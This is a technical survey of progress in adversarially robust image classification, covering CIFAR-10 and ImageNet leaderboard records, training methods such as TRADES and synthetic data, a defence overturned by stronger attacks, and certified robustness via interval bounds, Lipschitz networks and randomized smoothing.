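| 2019 | extra unlabelled photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images instead of extra photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
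| 2023 | 50 million better synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | redesigned layers | modified WideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images, deeper network | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2024 | sparsified activations (MeanSparse) | the previous network, modified | 93.60% | 73.10% |

Two of these results were not records. A network trained with extra photographs had already reached 66.56% in March 2021. MeanSparse first scored 75.28%, but a stronger attack later reduced its accuracy below that of the network it was meant to improve.

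The 65.87% result dates from October 2020, close to the middle of the period. Robust accuracy rose by 21.8 points up to that result (about 6.5 points a year) and by 7.8 points after it (about 2 points a year). Part of this slowdown is expected because there were fewer errors left to remove, but the share of remaining errors removed also fell, from 39% in the first half to 23% in the slightly longer second half.

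Some of the gain came from better classification of unaltered images. The 2017 network misclassified 12.9% of these, and AutoAttack added 43.1 percentage points of error. For the newer network, with 73.71% accuracy under attack, the figures are 6.3% and 20.0 points. AutoAttack thus overturned about half of the 2017 network's correct answers and about a fifth of the newer network's.

All of these scores are upper bounds, but they seem fairly tight for plain adversarially trained networks. When three of the leaderboard papers tested their own networks, adding another attack to AutoAttack lowered the scores by at most 0.13 points. MALT, an outside attack, lowered the scores of two networks in the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100 by 0.01 and 0.06 points.

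### A loss with two terms

The first big step was a change to the training loss. Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked images, so a single term had to teach the network both to recognize a cat and to keep calling it a cat under attack. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) separated the two tasks in a loss called TRADES. Write p(x) for the list of probabilities that the network gives to the labels of image x. Training then solves

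$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. The attacker looks for the allowed change to the image that moves the probabilities furthest from their values on the clean image, whether or not those values were right. The number β sets the weight of this second term.

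Suppose a network gives a clean cat picture a 90% probability of "cat" and 10% of "dog", and the worst attack changes these to 60% and 40%. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and the divergence is about 0.23. A second network gives 60% and 40% both before and after the attack, so its ordinary loss is about 0.51 and its divergence is zero. At β = 1, the first network has the lower total, 0.33 against 0.51. At β = 5, its total rises to 1.24, while the second network's stays at 0.51. A high β therefore favours a network that is less confident in the right answer but whose predictions change less under attack, which is one way that training for robustness can reduce clean accuracy.

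With the same architecture as the 2017 network, TRADES cut the errors caused by the attack by 11.3 points and added 2.2 points of error on clean images. (Its designers trained for a budget of 0.031, a shade under 8/255, which makes very little difference.)

The new loss may not account for all of this gain. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice and colleagues, 2020) showed that a network's robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines, while its robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Rice and colleagues used the older loss but stopped training near the peak. Their network has 53.42% robust accuracy on the leaderboard, about the same as the TRADES network, although theirs is twice as wide.

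TRADES became the usual choice anyway, and Bartoldson and colleagues used it with β = 5 for their 73.71% network. The best β depends on the architecture. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute how each patch relates to all the others. When they raised β from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, but robust accuracy stayed between 70.69% and 71.31%. Above β = 3, the heavier penalty lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness.

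### More photographs, then synthetic ones

The decline that Rice and colleagues found is a form of overfitting. The network learns to resist attacks on its training images in a way that does not carry over to new ones. The obvious remedy is more training images, since CIFAR-10 has only 50,000.

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon and colleagues, 2019) added half a million photographs from the large web collection that CIFAR-10 came from. These had no class labels, so Carmon and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to guess them, then ran TRADES on all the data. Some guesses were wrong, but the second term of TRADES does not use the label, so even a mislabelled photograph can help train the network to keep its prediction stable. Robust accuracy rose to 59.53% with a smaller network than before, and clean accuracy rose by almost five points.

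*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal and colleagues, 2020) makes it possible to separate the effects of data and size, because the leaderboard lists several versions of its network:

- A WideResNet-70-16 scored 57.14% without extra photographs and 65.87% with them, a gain of 8.7 points from data.
- With extra photographs, the smaller WideResNet-28-10 scored 62.76%, so the larger network was worth 3.1 points.
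- Without extra photographs, a WideResNet-34-20 scored 56.82%, only 0.3 points less than the much deeper WideResNet-70-16.

The network sizes differ slightly between these pairs, but the results suggest that a large network needs a lot of data before its size helps much. The WideResNet-28-10 also beat Carmon and colleagues' network of the same shape by 3.2 points. The difference probably came from training details, such as averaging the weights over many steps and using smoother activation functions (the simple curves a network applies to its intermediate values).

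Few classification tasks have a collection of similar photographs available for extra training data. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues used generated images instead, in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. They produced 100 million images with a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, and their WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10% accuracy under attack. That is nine points higher than the same architecture had reached with the original images alone, and about the same as it had reached with extra photographs.

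This is surprising, since the generator had seen nothing beyond the same 50,000 images. A likely explanation is that it supplies endless plausible variations, so the classifier can no longer get by with memorizing. Wu and colleagues measured the effect directly. They trained a vision transformer several times and changed only the share of synthetic images in the training mix:

| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
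|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

A network trained without any real CIFAR-10 images was almost 17 points more robust than one trained only on real CIFAR-10 images. Transformers need more data than WideResNets, so the effect is probably smaller for the networks in the main table.

The quality of the synthetic images matters as well as their number. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang and colleagues, 2023) switched to a newer generator that made more realistic images. A WideResNet-28-10 trained on 20 million of them scored 67.31%, against 63.38% for the same architecture with 100 million of the older kind. The WideResNet-70-16 gained 4.6 points with half as many images. Other training settings may account for part of these gains, but better images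 are the main difference between the two methods.

Later in 2023, *Robust Principles* (Peng and colleagues) changed the WideResNet architecture, including its ratio of depth to width and the design of its blocks of layers. Robust accuracy rose by 0.38 points. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that further changes to WideResNets would gain little.

Bartoldson and colleagues returned to the unmodified design and trained a larger network, WideResNet-94-16, on 300 million different synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. This network scored 2.6 points higher than Peng's. They had first worked out how best to divide a given amount of computation between network size and amount of data. With about as much training computation as Wang and colleagues used, they trained a WideResNet-82-8 that was a third the size of Wang's network and scored 71.59%, almost a point higher.

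### MeanSparse and the 75% record

The last step in the table, MeanSparse, requires no new training. It adds an operation after the activation functions of a trained network. The operation replaces each intermediate value with that value's average over many images if the two differ by less than a threshold, and otherwise leaves the value unchanged. For instance, if a value averages 2.0 and the threshold is 0.3, then 1.9 and 2.2 both become 2.0, while 2.4 stays the same. The designers reasoned that small variations around the average contribute little to correct classification but are very useful to an attacker.

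This seemed to help under AutoAttack. It raised the accuracy of Peng's network from 71.07% to 72.08% and Bartoldson's from 73.71% to 75.28%, which was the highest score on the leaderboard.

However, the operation masks gradients in the same way as thermometer encoding. A value near its average can shift without changing the output until it crosses the threshold, where the output jumps. Athalye and colleagues used a smoothed gradient against thermometer encoding, and an attack of this kind lowered the best score here to 73.10%.

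The pattern was the same on every benchmark. The earlier l2 and ImageNet scores below come from *VanillaBench*, and the corrected ones come from the model tables that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software.

| Benchmark | Original network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity (Bartoldson's network) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
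| CIFAR-10, l-infinity (Peng's network) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

MeanSparse clearly does not help, since the modified network scored lower than the original in all five cases. Most of the differences are under a point, so it is hard to say whether MeanSparse does any harm.

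AutoAttack did not flag its scores for MeanSparse as unreliable, but it did flag its score for another entry, which added a component based on differential equations to an existing network. The network scores 66.56% on its own. With the added component it scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but accuracy fell to 64.20% when the attacker made adversarial examples on the original network and copied them across. Croce and colleagues ask for outside attacks on leaderboard entries because they worry that new defences will become adapted to AutoAttack. Both cases support that worry, and in both the suspicious part was something unusual added to an ordinary network.

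### Since 2024

Once MeanSparse's score is corrected, the record on the main track is 73.71%, set in 2024. *VanillaBench*, compiled in mid-2026, still ranks MeanSparse first because it uses the AutoAttack scores. It reports no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024.

This may reflect the leaderboard more than the research. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, showed no updates to RobustBench's code since the end of March. The leaderboard also lists only the networks that teams submit, and at least one unlisted network has a higher score.

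That network is the largest vision transformer trained by Wu and colleagues. They report 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy. Their paper describes this as a gain of 3.9 points because it compares the result with Peng's network. The result would still be a new record, 1.3 points above Bartoldson's.

Wu and colleagues used the same synthetic images as Wang and the same TRADES loss, so the gain had to come from the architecture and the training schedule. A base-sized transformer scored 71.31% when trained for 2,000 epochs and 72.52% when trained for 6,000. A larger transformer scored 72.17% with 2,000 epochs. The 74.97% result required both the larger network and 10,000 epochs, or about 500 million training images, counting repeats, at the usual 50,000 images per CIFAR-10 epoch. They also changed the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The new one was essential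 for the transformers but raised a WideResNet-28-10's score by only 0.11 points, so it doesn't explain the transformers' advantage over WideResNets.

The RobustBench team has not checked the 74.97%. But a vision transformer has ordinary gradients, and AutoAttack has been a good test of such networks, so there is no particular reason to expect the score to fall as MeanSparse's did. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore probably about 74% or 75%. Some other unlisted network may have done better, but a much higher score would not fit the trend of the last few years.

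In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest to predict this same number for the middle of each year from 2022 to 2025. After the first year, he concluded that robustness had improved more slowly than the forecasters predicted, while progress on the contest's mathematics and language benchmarks had been faster than they predicted. By the dates on the leaderboard, the 2022 outcome was 66.56%, which was no higher than the record from March 2021. The outcome rose to 70.69% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024. It was still 73.71% in 2025, or 75.28% if MeanSparse is counted at its original score.

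### The other benchmarks

The slowdown after 2020 is uneven. The table gives the best listed robust accuracy at three points, using the corrected scores for MeanSparse.

| Benchmark | 2019 | 2020 | Best listed in 2026 | Year of that result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 59.53% | 65.87% | 73.71% | 2024 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 69.24% | 80.53% | 84.97% | 2023 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 28.42% | 36.88% | 42.66% | 2023 |
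| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 29.22% | 38.14% | 59.68% | 2023 |

Results on CIFAR-10 under l2 and on CIFAR-100 improved much as they did on the main track, and for the same reasons. Wang's better synthetic images produced the top listed result on both, and Wu and colleagues report slightly higher scores for their transformers, 86.06% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. Scores remain much lower on CIFAR-100, which has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. AutoAttack still makes the best network there misclassify 43% of the images it otherwise gets right.

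ImageNet is the exception, as its record accuracy under attack rose by 21.5 points after 2020, while CIFAR-10's rose by less than eight. Adversarial training on full-sized photographs takes a lot of computation, and the strongest entries from 2019 and 2020 were all versions of the ResNet, an older design. Most of the later gain came from newer architectures and more thorough training.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores of four such networks on the same 1,000 images. A ResNet-101 with a fairly short training schedule classified 42.2% of them correctly under AutoAttack. The other three were newer designs, trained for 300 epochs with stronger augmentation (random distortions that add variety to the training images). A mid-sized vision transformer reached 49.7%, while ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, each with nearly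 200 million weights, reached 60.1% and 62.3%.

These four networks differ in size, design and training, but the tables from Croce and colleagues also include networks that differ in fewer ways. Two teams adversarially trained a Swin-B, a smaller relative of Swin-L. The 2022 version scored 38.30% and the 2023 version 56.16%, so differences in training alone can change accuracy by almost 18 points. Size has a steadier effect. In one 2023 paper, four adversarially trained ConvNeXts, from tiny to large, scored 49.46%, 52.42%, 56.14% and 57.70%.

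ImageNet progress then seems to have stopped as well. The Swin-L dates from February 2023 and scores 59.56% on the leaderboard's 5,000 images. The current leader is ahead by 0.12 points, well within the sampling error. Reznik and colleagues still count the 2023 Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L among the state of the art, but they consulted the leaderboard in February 2025, so their choice may just reflect that date. Their figure for Swin-L is 2.7 points above the leaderboard's. With only 1,000 images, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so small differences between scores from different papers mean very little.

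One much higher ImageNet result is missing from the leaderboard. AdvXL, published in 2024, adversarially trained very large vision transformers on about a billion captioned web images. Most of the training used small images and a weak attack that took little compute, and a short final stage used full-sized images and a stronger attack. The team reported about 71% robust accuracy at the standard budget, about 11 points above the previous record. If that holds up, the ImageNet plateau since 2023 mostly reflects how few groups have the compute for this much training. The result would also match CIFAR-10, where large amounts of additional data produced the biggest gains.

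### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy but rarely compare it with an ordinary network's. *VanillaBench* makes this comparison for the 186 robust models on RobustBench's four tracks. It subtracts an ordinary model's clean accuracy from each robust model's, using several reference points. These include the best published ordinary model for the dataset and an ordinary network with the same architecture, or with the most similar architecture for which a figure exists. The gaps below are in percentage points.

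| Benchmark | Robust models | Best ordinary model | Average gap to it, all robust models | Average gap to it, ten most robust | Average gap to similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 98 | 99.50% | 12.0 | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 20 | 99.50% | 7.7 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 38 | 96.08% | 29.5 | 21.2 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 30 | 91.00% | 17.9 | 13.1 | 8.5 |

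On the main track, the top robust networks label about 93.6% of clean images correctly. They make 6.4 errors per hundred images, about thirteen times the 0.5 errors made by a network that is 99.5% accurate. A company that deploys the robust network would have this higher error rate even if no one ever attacked it.

The comparison with the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to robustness itself, because part of the gap comes from extra training data. The 91.00% on ImageNet belongs to CoCa, a 2022 model trained on billions of images outside ImageNet, and most of the robust networks on the leaderboard did not have datasets that large. *VanillaBench* also reports gaps to models without extra data, but its best ImageNet reference in that category is also 91.00%, so its filter must have failed to exclude CoCa or a similar model. The paper acknowledges that the labels it used for this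 filtering may be imperfect.

Comparing similar architectures avoids most of this problem, but *VanillaBench* had no ordinary accuracy for the exact architectures of 94 models, so it used the nearest relative. For the WideResNet-70-16, this was the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, at 95.34%. That explains why one robust CIFAR-10 network beats its ordinary counterpart by 0.40 points. When the paper counts only exact matches, the average gaps are 7.9 points for CIFAR-10 under l-infinity, 4.0 for CIFAR-10 under l2, 14.0 for CIFAR-100 and 8.5 for ImageNet.

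Averages over all 186 models also include a lot of old work. The leaderboard has an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy, which can serve as a fixed reference for robust networks of the same shape. Carmon's network from 2019 is 5.1 points below it and Wang's from 2023 only 2.3 points below, even though Wang's is also 7.8 points more robust. The price has thus roughly halved while robustness improved. (An ordinary network might also do better than 94.78% with Wang's 20 million synthetic images, in which case the remaining price is somewhat higher than 2.3 points.)

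There is a theoretical reason to expect that some of the loss in accuracy on unperturbed inputs will remain. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task in which one strong feature gives the right label, say, 95% of the time, and thousands of weak features are each slightly correlated with the label. An ordinary classifier combines the weak features and is almost always right. An attacker with a small budget can reverse all those correlations at once, as in the linear cat-and-dog example, so a robust classifier has to ignore the weak features and is only 95% accurate. Real photographs need not be like this, but the example shows that the features that make a classifier accurate can also make it vulnerable.

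Some teams reduce the loss of clean accuracy by combining two networks. MixedNUTS, an entry from 2024, mixes the predictions of an accurate ordinary network and a robust one. Robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack, and MixedNUTS adjusts the robust network's scores to widen this difference. On CIFAR-100 it has 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for Wang's network, so it gains almost eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it reaches 95.19% and 69.71%. Its designers tested it with an adaptive version of AutoAttack, which lowered the CIFAR-10 score by only 0.37 points. But the combination is more complicated than a plain network, and after MeanSparse, there is more reason to doubt its robust accuracy than Wang's until outsiders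 have attacked it too.

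## How much robustness can be proved?

A better attack could still lower any score on the leaderboard, as happened to MeanSparse. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it counts only images with a certificate, a proof that no change within the budget makes the network misclassify the image. On CIFAR-10 at the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255, the best published certified accuracy seems to be about 42%, far below the best networks' accuracy of about 74% under attack.

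Most certificates come from interval bounds, Lipschitz bounds or randomized smoothing. Researchers mainly use interval bounds for l-infinity budgets and the other two for l2 budgets.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, gives every input a range instead of a single value and works out, layer by layer, which ranges the later values can fall in. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, illustrate it with a network that has two inputs:

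$$y = 2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2).$$

ReLU is a common activation function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose each input can be anything from −1 to 1. Their sum then lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU of the sum lies between 0 and 2, and so does y. This proves that y is never negative for any of the infinitely many possible inputs, without testing any of them.

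The general rule is hardly more complicated. If the inputs to a layer lie in a box with centre c and half-width r, and the layer has weights W and constants b, the outputs lie in a box with

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| is W without its minus signs. For a ReLU, the method simply applies the function to both ends of each range. At the last layer it computes a lower bound on the gap between the correct label's score and every other score. If all these lower bounds are positive, the image is certified.

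For the linear cat-and-dog classifier, the rule gives r' ≈ 0.96, exactly the shift that the worst attack achieves. With several layers, the bound becomes too wide because IBP ignores how the intermediate values depend on each other. If a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁, with both inputs again between −1 and 1, then a − b = x₂ also lies between −1 and 1. But IBP uses only the separate ranges of a (−2 to 2) and b (−1 to 1), which gives a range of −3 to 3 for a − b. This excess can grow exponentially with depth, so IBP can prove almost no robustness for an ordinary deep network.

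A more precise verifier splits the problem into cases. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so once every neuron's input is restricted to one side, the whole network is linear and the bound is easy to compute exactly. The verifier picks a neuron whose input could fall on either side, treats the two cases separately, and keeps splitting until it has proved the claim or found a counterexample. This procedure, called branch and bound, always gets the right answer given enough time, but splitting on 30 neurons can produce more than a billion cases.

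Mao and colleagues allowed their verifier 1,000 seconds per image. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, it failed to certify any of the first ten images, so they put the certified accuracy at roughly zero. The same networks classified about 72% of images correctly under attacks with a budget of 2/255. They may well be robust on most of those images, but the verifier could not prove it in the time allowed.

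### Training a network for the proof

Certified training makes the network easier to verify. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst example that an attack finds, but the true worst-case loss can be higher. Interval bound propagation (IBP) training instead minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed from the intervals, which favors networks with narrow intervals. An IBP training step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one, which is less than an adversarial training step takes.

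The crudest bound is still the most useful one for training. Tighter bounds often produce worse networks, apparently because they make the loss less smooth and harder to minimize.

Narrow intervals come at a price, since they require strong constraints on the weights and leave many neurons switched off. Newer methods try to constrain the network less. SABR first runs PGD to find an adversarial example and then computes interval bounds only for a small box around it. MTL-IBP mixes the two losses:

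$$L = (1-\tau)\,L_{\text{PGD}} + \tau\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

Mao and colleagues found that the best value of τ, the weight given to keeping intervals narrow, was 0.01 at a budget of 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. A small weight is therefore enough to make an adversarially trained network verifiable at the smaller budget, but the larger one requires half the total weight.

Neither of these mixed losses is a valid bound on the worst case, but neither needs to be, because a separate verifier proves robustness after training. The choice of verifier matters a great deal. On the same MTL-IBP network for 2/255, plain interval bounds certify 0.62% of test images, a method that adds linear bounds certifies 23.31%, and branch and bound certifies 64.41%. For a network trained with IBP alone, plain interval bounds certify 54.22%, and branch and bound adds less than two percentage points.

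### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network with each method, tuning each one separately. Ordinary training gives this network 91.27% clean accuracy. EDAC is a more recent form of adversarial training.

| Training method | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% |
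| IBP | 2/255 | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 77.86% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 78.71% | about 0% | 35.93% |
| EDAC | 8/255 | 78.95% | about 0% | 42.48% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.71% | 35.34% | 36.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |

For the certified networks, the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy are nearly equal. The true robust accuracy of the IBP network at 8/255 lies between 35.28% and 35.48%, so a perfect verifier would raise its certified accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and any larger improvement has to come from a different network.

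On the small network in the table, EDAC reaches only 42.48% under attack, seven points above the best certified result. Most of the remaining gap to the leaderboard's 74% comes from using much larger networks and hundreds of millions of synthetic images. Larger networks are a problem for interval methods because the computation needed for exact verification can grow exponentially with size.

### How tuning shrank the gains

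IBP had already reached 34.97% at 8/255 in a 2021 paper, and the best figure in the later papers that Mao and colleagues cite is 35.44%. Even this half-point difference may not be real, because new papers usually copied the older methods' scores instead of rerunning them, although the verifiers and time limits had changed. The older methods were also poorly tuned, and several implementations handled batch normalization (a rescaling of intermediate values using averages over a batch of images) incorrectly.

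After Mao and colleagues corrected for this, the lead over IBP at 8/255 shrank from 0.47 points to 0.13. Over three training runs, IBP averaged 34.99% and MTL-IBP 35.23%, with standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.3, so the two may well be equally good. On handwritten digits at a budget of 0.3, the published certified errors were 6.90% for IBP and 6.38% for the best newer methods. After tuning, they were 6.20% and 6.05%. The progress at 2/255 is more certain, since the newer methods' lead was 10.4 points in the published figures and is still 8.4 points after tuning.

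Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched 300 configurations per method on each benchmark to find the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP, an older method that combines intervals with linear bounds, gained the most. At 2/255 its certified accuracy rose from 57.11% to 60.94% and its clean accuracy from 67.60% to 76.33%. The best certified accuracy of any method at 2/255 barely moved, from 64.41% to 64.54%, and at 8/255 every method stayed at around 34% to 35%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger budgets has stalled.

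They also tested the common practice of choosing training settings by their results on the test images. When they chose settings on held-out training images instead, the trade-offs at 2/255 were worse for every method. The published averages are therefore somewhat too high as a guide to new images, although each proof for a test image remains valid.

The methods also tend to fail on the same images. At 8/255, all six certified training methods in Mao's comparison certify 2,268 of the 10,000 test images, and 5,206 are not certified by any of them. If their failures were independent, these numbers would be about 18 and 766. Some images seem to be hard for certified training in general.

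### Networks whose scores change slowly

A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. If a classifier with two labels gives an image the score f(x) and decides by the sign, an attacker has to move the score all the way to zero. The image is therefore safe within a radius of

$$R = \frac{|f(x)|}{K}.$$

The cat-and-dog classifier has an l2 Lipschitz constant of 0.01 × √3072 ≈ 0.55. A cat picture with a score of 0.90 is safe against every change with an l2 norm below 0.90/0.55, or about 1.6.

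With many labels, an attacker can lower the correct score and raise a wrong one at the same time, which costs the defender a factor of √2. Chiron and colleagues give the radius as

$$R = \frac{z_y - \max_{j\neq y} z_j}{\sqrt{2}\,L},$$

where the numerator is the margin, the correct label's lead over the runner-up, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores. If "cat" scores 3.0, "dog" scores 1.6 and L is 1, the radius is about 0.99. Multiplying all scores by 100, which can stop PGD from working, makes no difference here because the margin and L grow by the same factor.

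Computing L exactly is NP-hard, but the product of the layers' constants is always an upper bound. This bound quickly becomes too loose to be useful as layers are added. If each of 32 layers has a constant of 1.1, the bound is about 21, even if the network never amplifies a change that much. Researchers therefore build networks from layers that preserve length, such as rotations, so that every factor is 1 and the product is close to the true value of L.

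Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this design up to two billion weights. Earlier networks of this kind had mostly stayed small because keeping the weight matrices length-preserving took so much extra computation. LipNeXt updates each matrix by a small rotation, which keeps it length-preserving apart from small rounding errors that the training program corrects once per pass through the data. Hu and colleagues also replaced convolutions, the usual way to combine information from neighbouring pixels. They proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves length only if it simply shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position and uses the rotations to mix them.

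These are its l2 results. The ImageNet rows come from two separately trained networks, and neither used synthetic images.

| Dataset | Weights | Clean accuracy | l2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with synthetic images | 512 million | 92.7% | 36/255 (0.14) | 81.7% |
| the same network | 512 million | 92.7% | 108/255 (0.42) | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 36/255 (0.14) | 41.2% |
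| ImageNet | 2 billion | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |

At radius 1 on ImageNet, the best earlier network of this type in the LipNeXt comparison had 14.2% certified accuracy. The gain at the small radius is less impressive. An earlier network with 86 million weights and synthetic training images had reached 40.7%, so LipNeXt gained half a point with more than twenty times as many weights. It might gain more if it also used synthetic images. Certified accuracy rises slowly with size. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, going from 64 million to a billion weights raised it from 22.9% to 30.0% at radius 1.

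### A better result at 8/255

The Lipschitz argument also works for l-infinity budgets, given the right kind of neuron. An ordinary neuron adds up weighted inputs, so thousands of tiny changes can accumulate. A neuron in an l-infinity-distance network instead computes

$$u = \max_i |x_i - w_i| + b,$$

the largest difference between its inputs and its weights. If no input moves by more than ε, the output cannot move by more than ε either, however many inputs there are. The same is then true of a whole network of such neurons, and an image is certified if the margin between its two top scores is more than 2ε. At 8/255 that means a margin of about 0.063, and checking it takes a single run of the network.

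Such networks are hard to train because each neuron's output depends on only one input at a time, so most weights get no gradient. Bohang Zhang and colleagues eased this problem in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2022) and reached 40.06% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That is almost five points above the best result in the comparison by Mao and colleagues, who left out such networks on the grounds that interval-based methods outperform the alternatives. Their claim is false at 8/255 but true at 2/255, where a successor of the distance networks certified about 57%, against 64% for MTL-IBP.

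*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl et al., 2023) then added synthetic images and raised the best result at 8/255 by 1.39 points, to about 42%. Synthetic images have helped adversarial training much more, but progress at this budget still looks less stalled than it does from the interval results alone.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, regardless of its internal structure. It classifies many copies of the image, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every colour value, and returns the most common label.

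Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). If the most common label comes up with probability p_A under the noise, and no other label with more than probability p_B, then the smoothed classifier's answer is constant within an l2 radius of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If σ is 0.5 and "cat" comes up 90% of the time, any other label comes up at most 10% of the time. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. If "cat" came up 99% of the time, the radius would be about 1.16.

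The proof works by finding the worst case. When an attacker shifts the image by a distance r, the whole cloud of noisy images shifts with it. The images that the classifier labels "cat" form a region containing 90% of the original cloud. Of all regions containing 90%, the one that loses the most when the cloud moves is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, with the cloud moving straight towards the boundary. The probability of "cat" then falls to Φ(1.28 − r/σ), which reaches one half at r = 1.28σ, or 0.64. Any other such region keeps at least as much of the cloud, so the guarantee holds regardless of how the network works internally.

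Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the program estimates it. A typical setup uses 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and 10,000 more to calculate a lower bound on its probability, with a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is only about 99.93%, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ. With σ = 0.5, no image can have a certified radius above 1.6, so larger radii need more noise.

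Colour values run from 0 to 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 obscures the picture. Cohen and colleagues trained the classifier on noisy images to handle this. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, put a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier to remove the noise in a single step. This closely resembles the purification defences that better attacks broke. But the guarantee treats the denoiser and the classifier as one unit and depends only on the vote counts, so masked gradients cannot inflate it.

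The denoiser sometimes estimates the noise incorrectly and produces a clean-looking image that differs from the original. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) used gradient steps to look for noise that leads to the most misleading denoised images, then trained the classifier on those images. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet.

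| Method | l2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues) | 71% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Denoiser and adversarially tuned classifier (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

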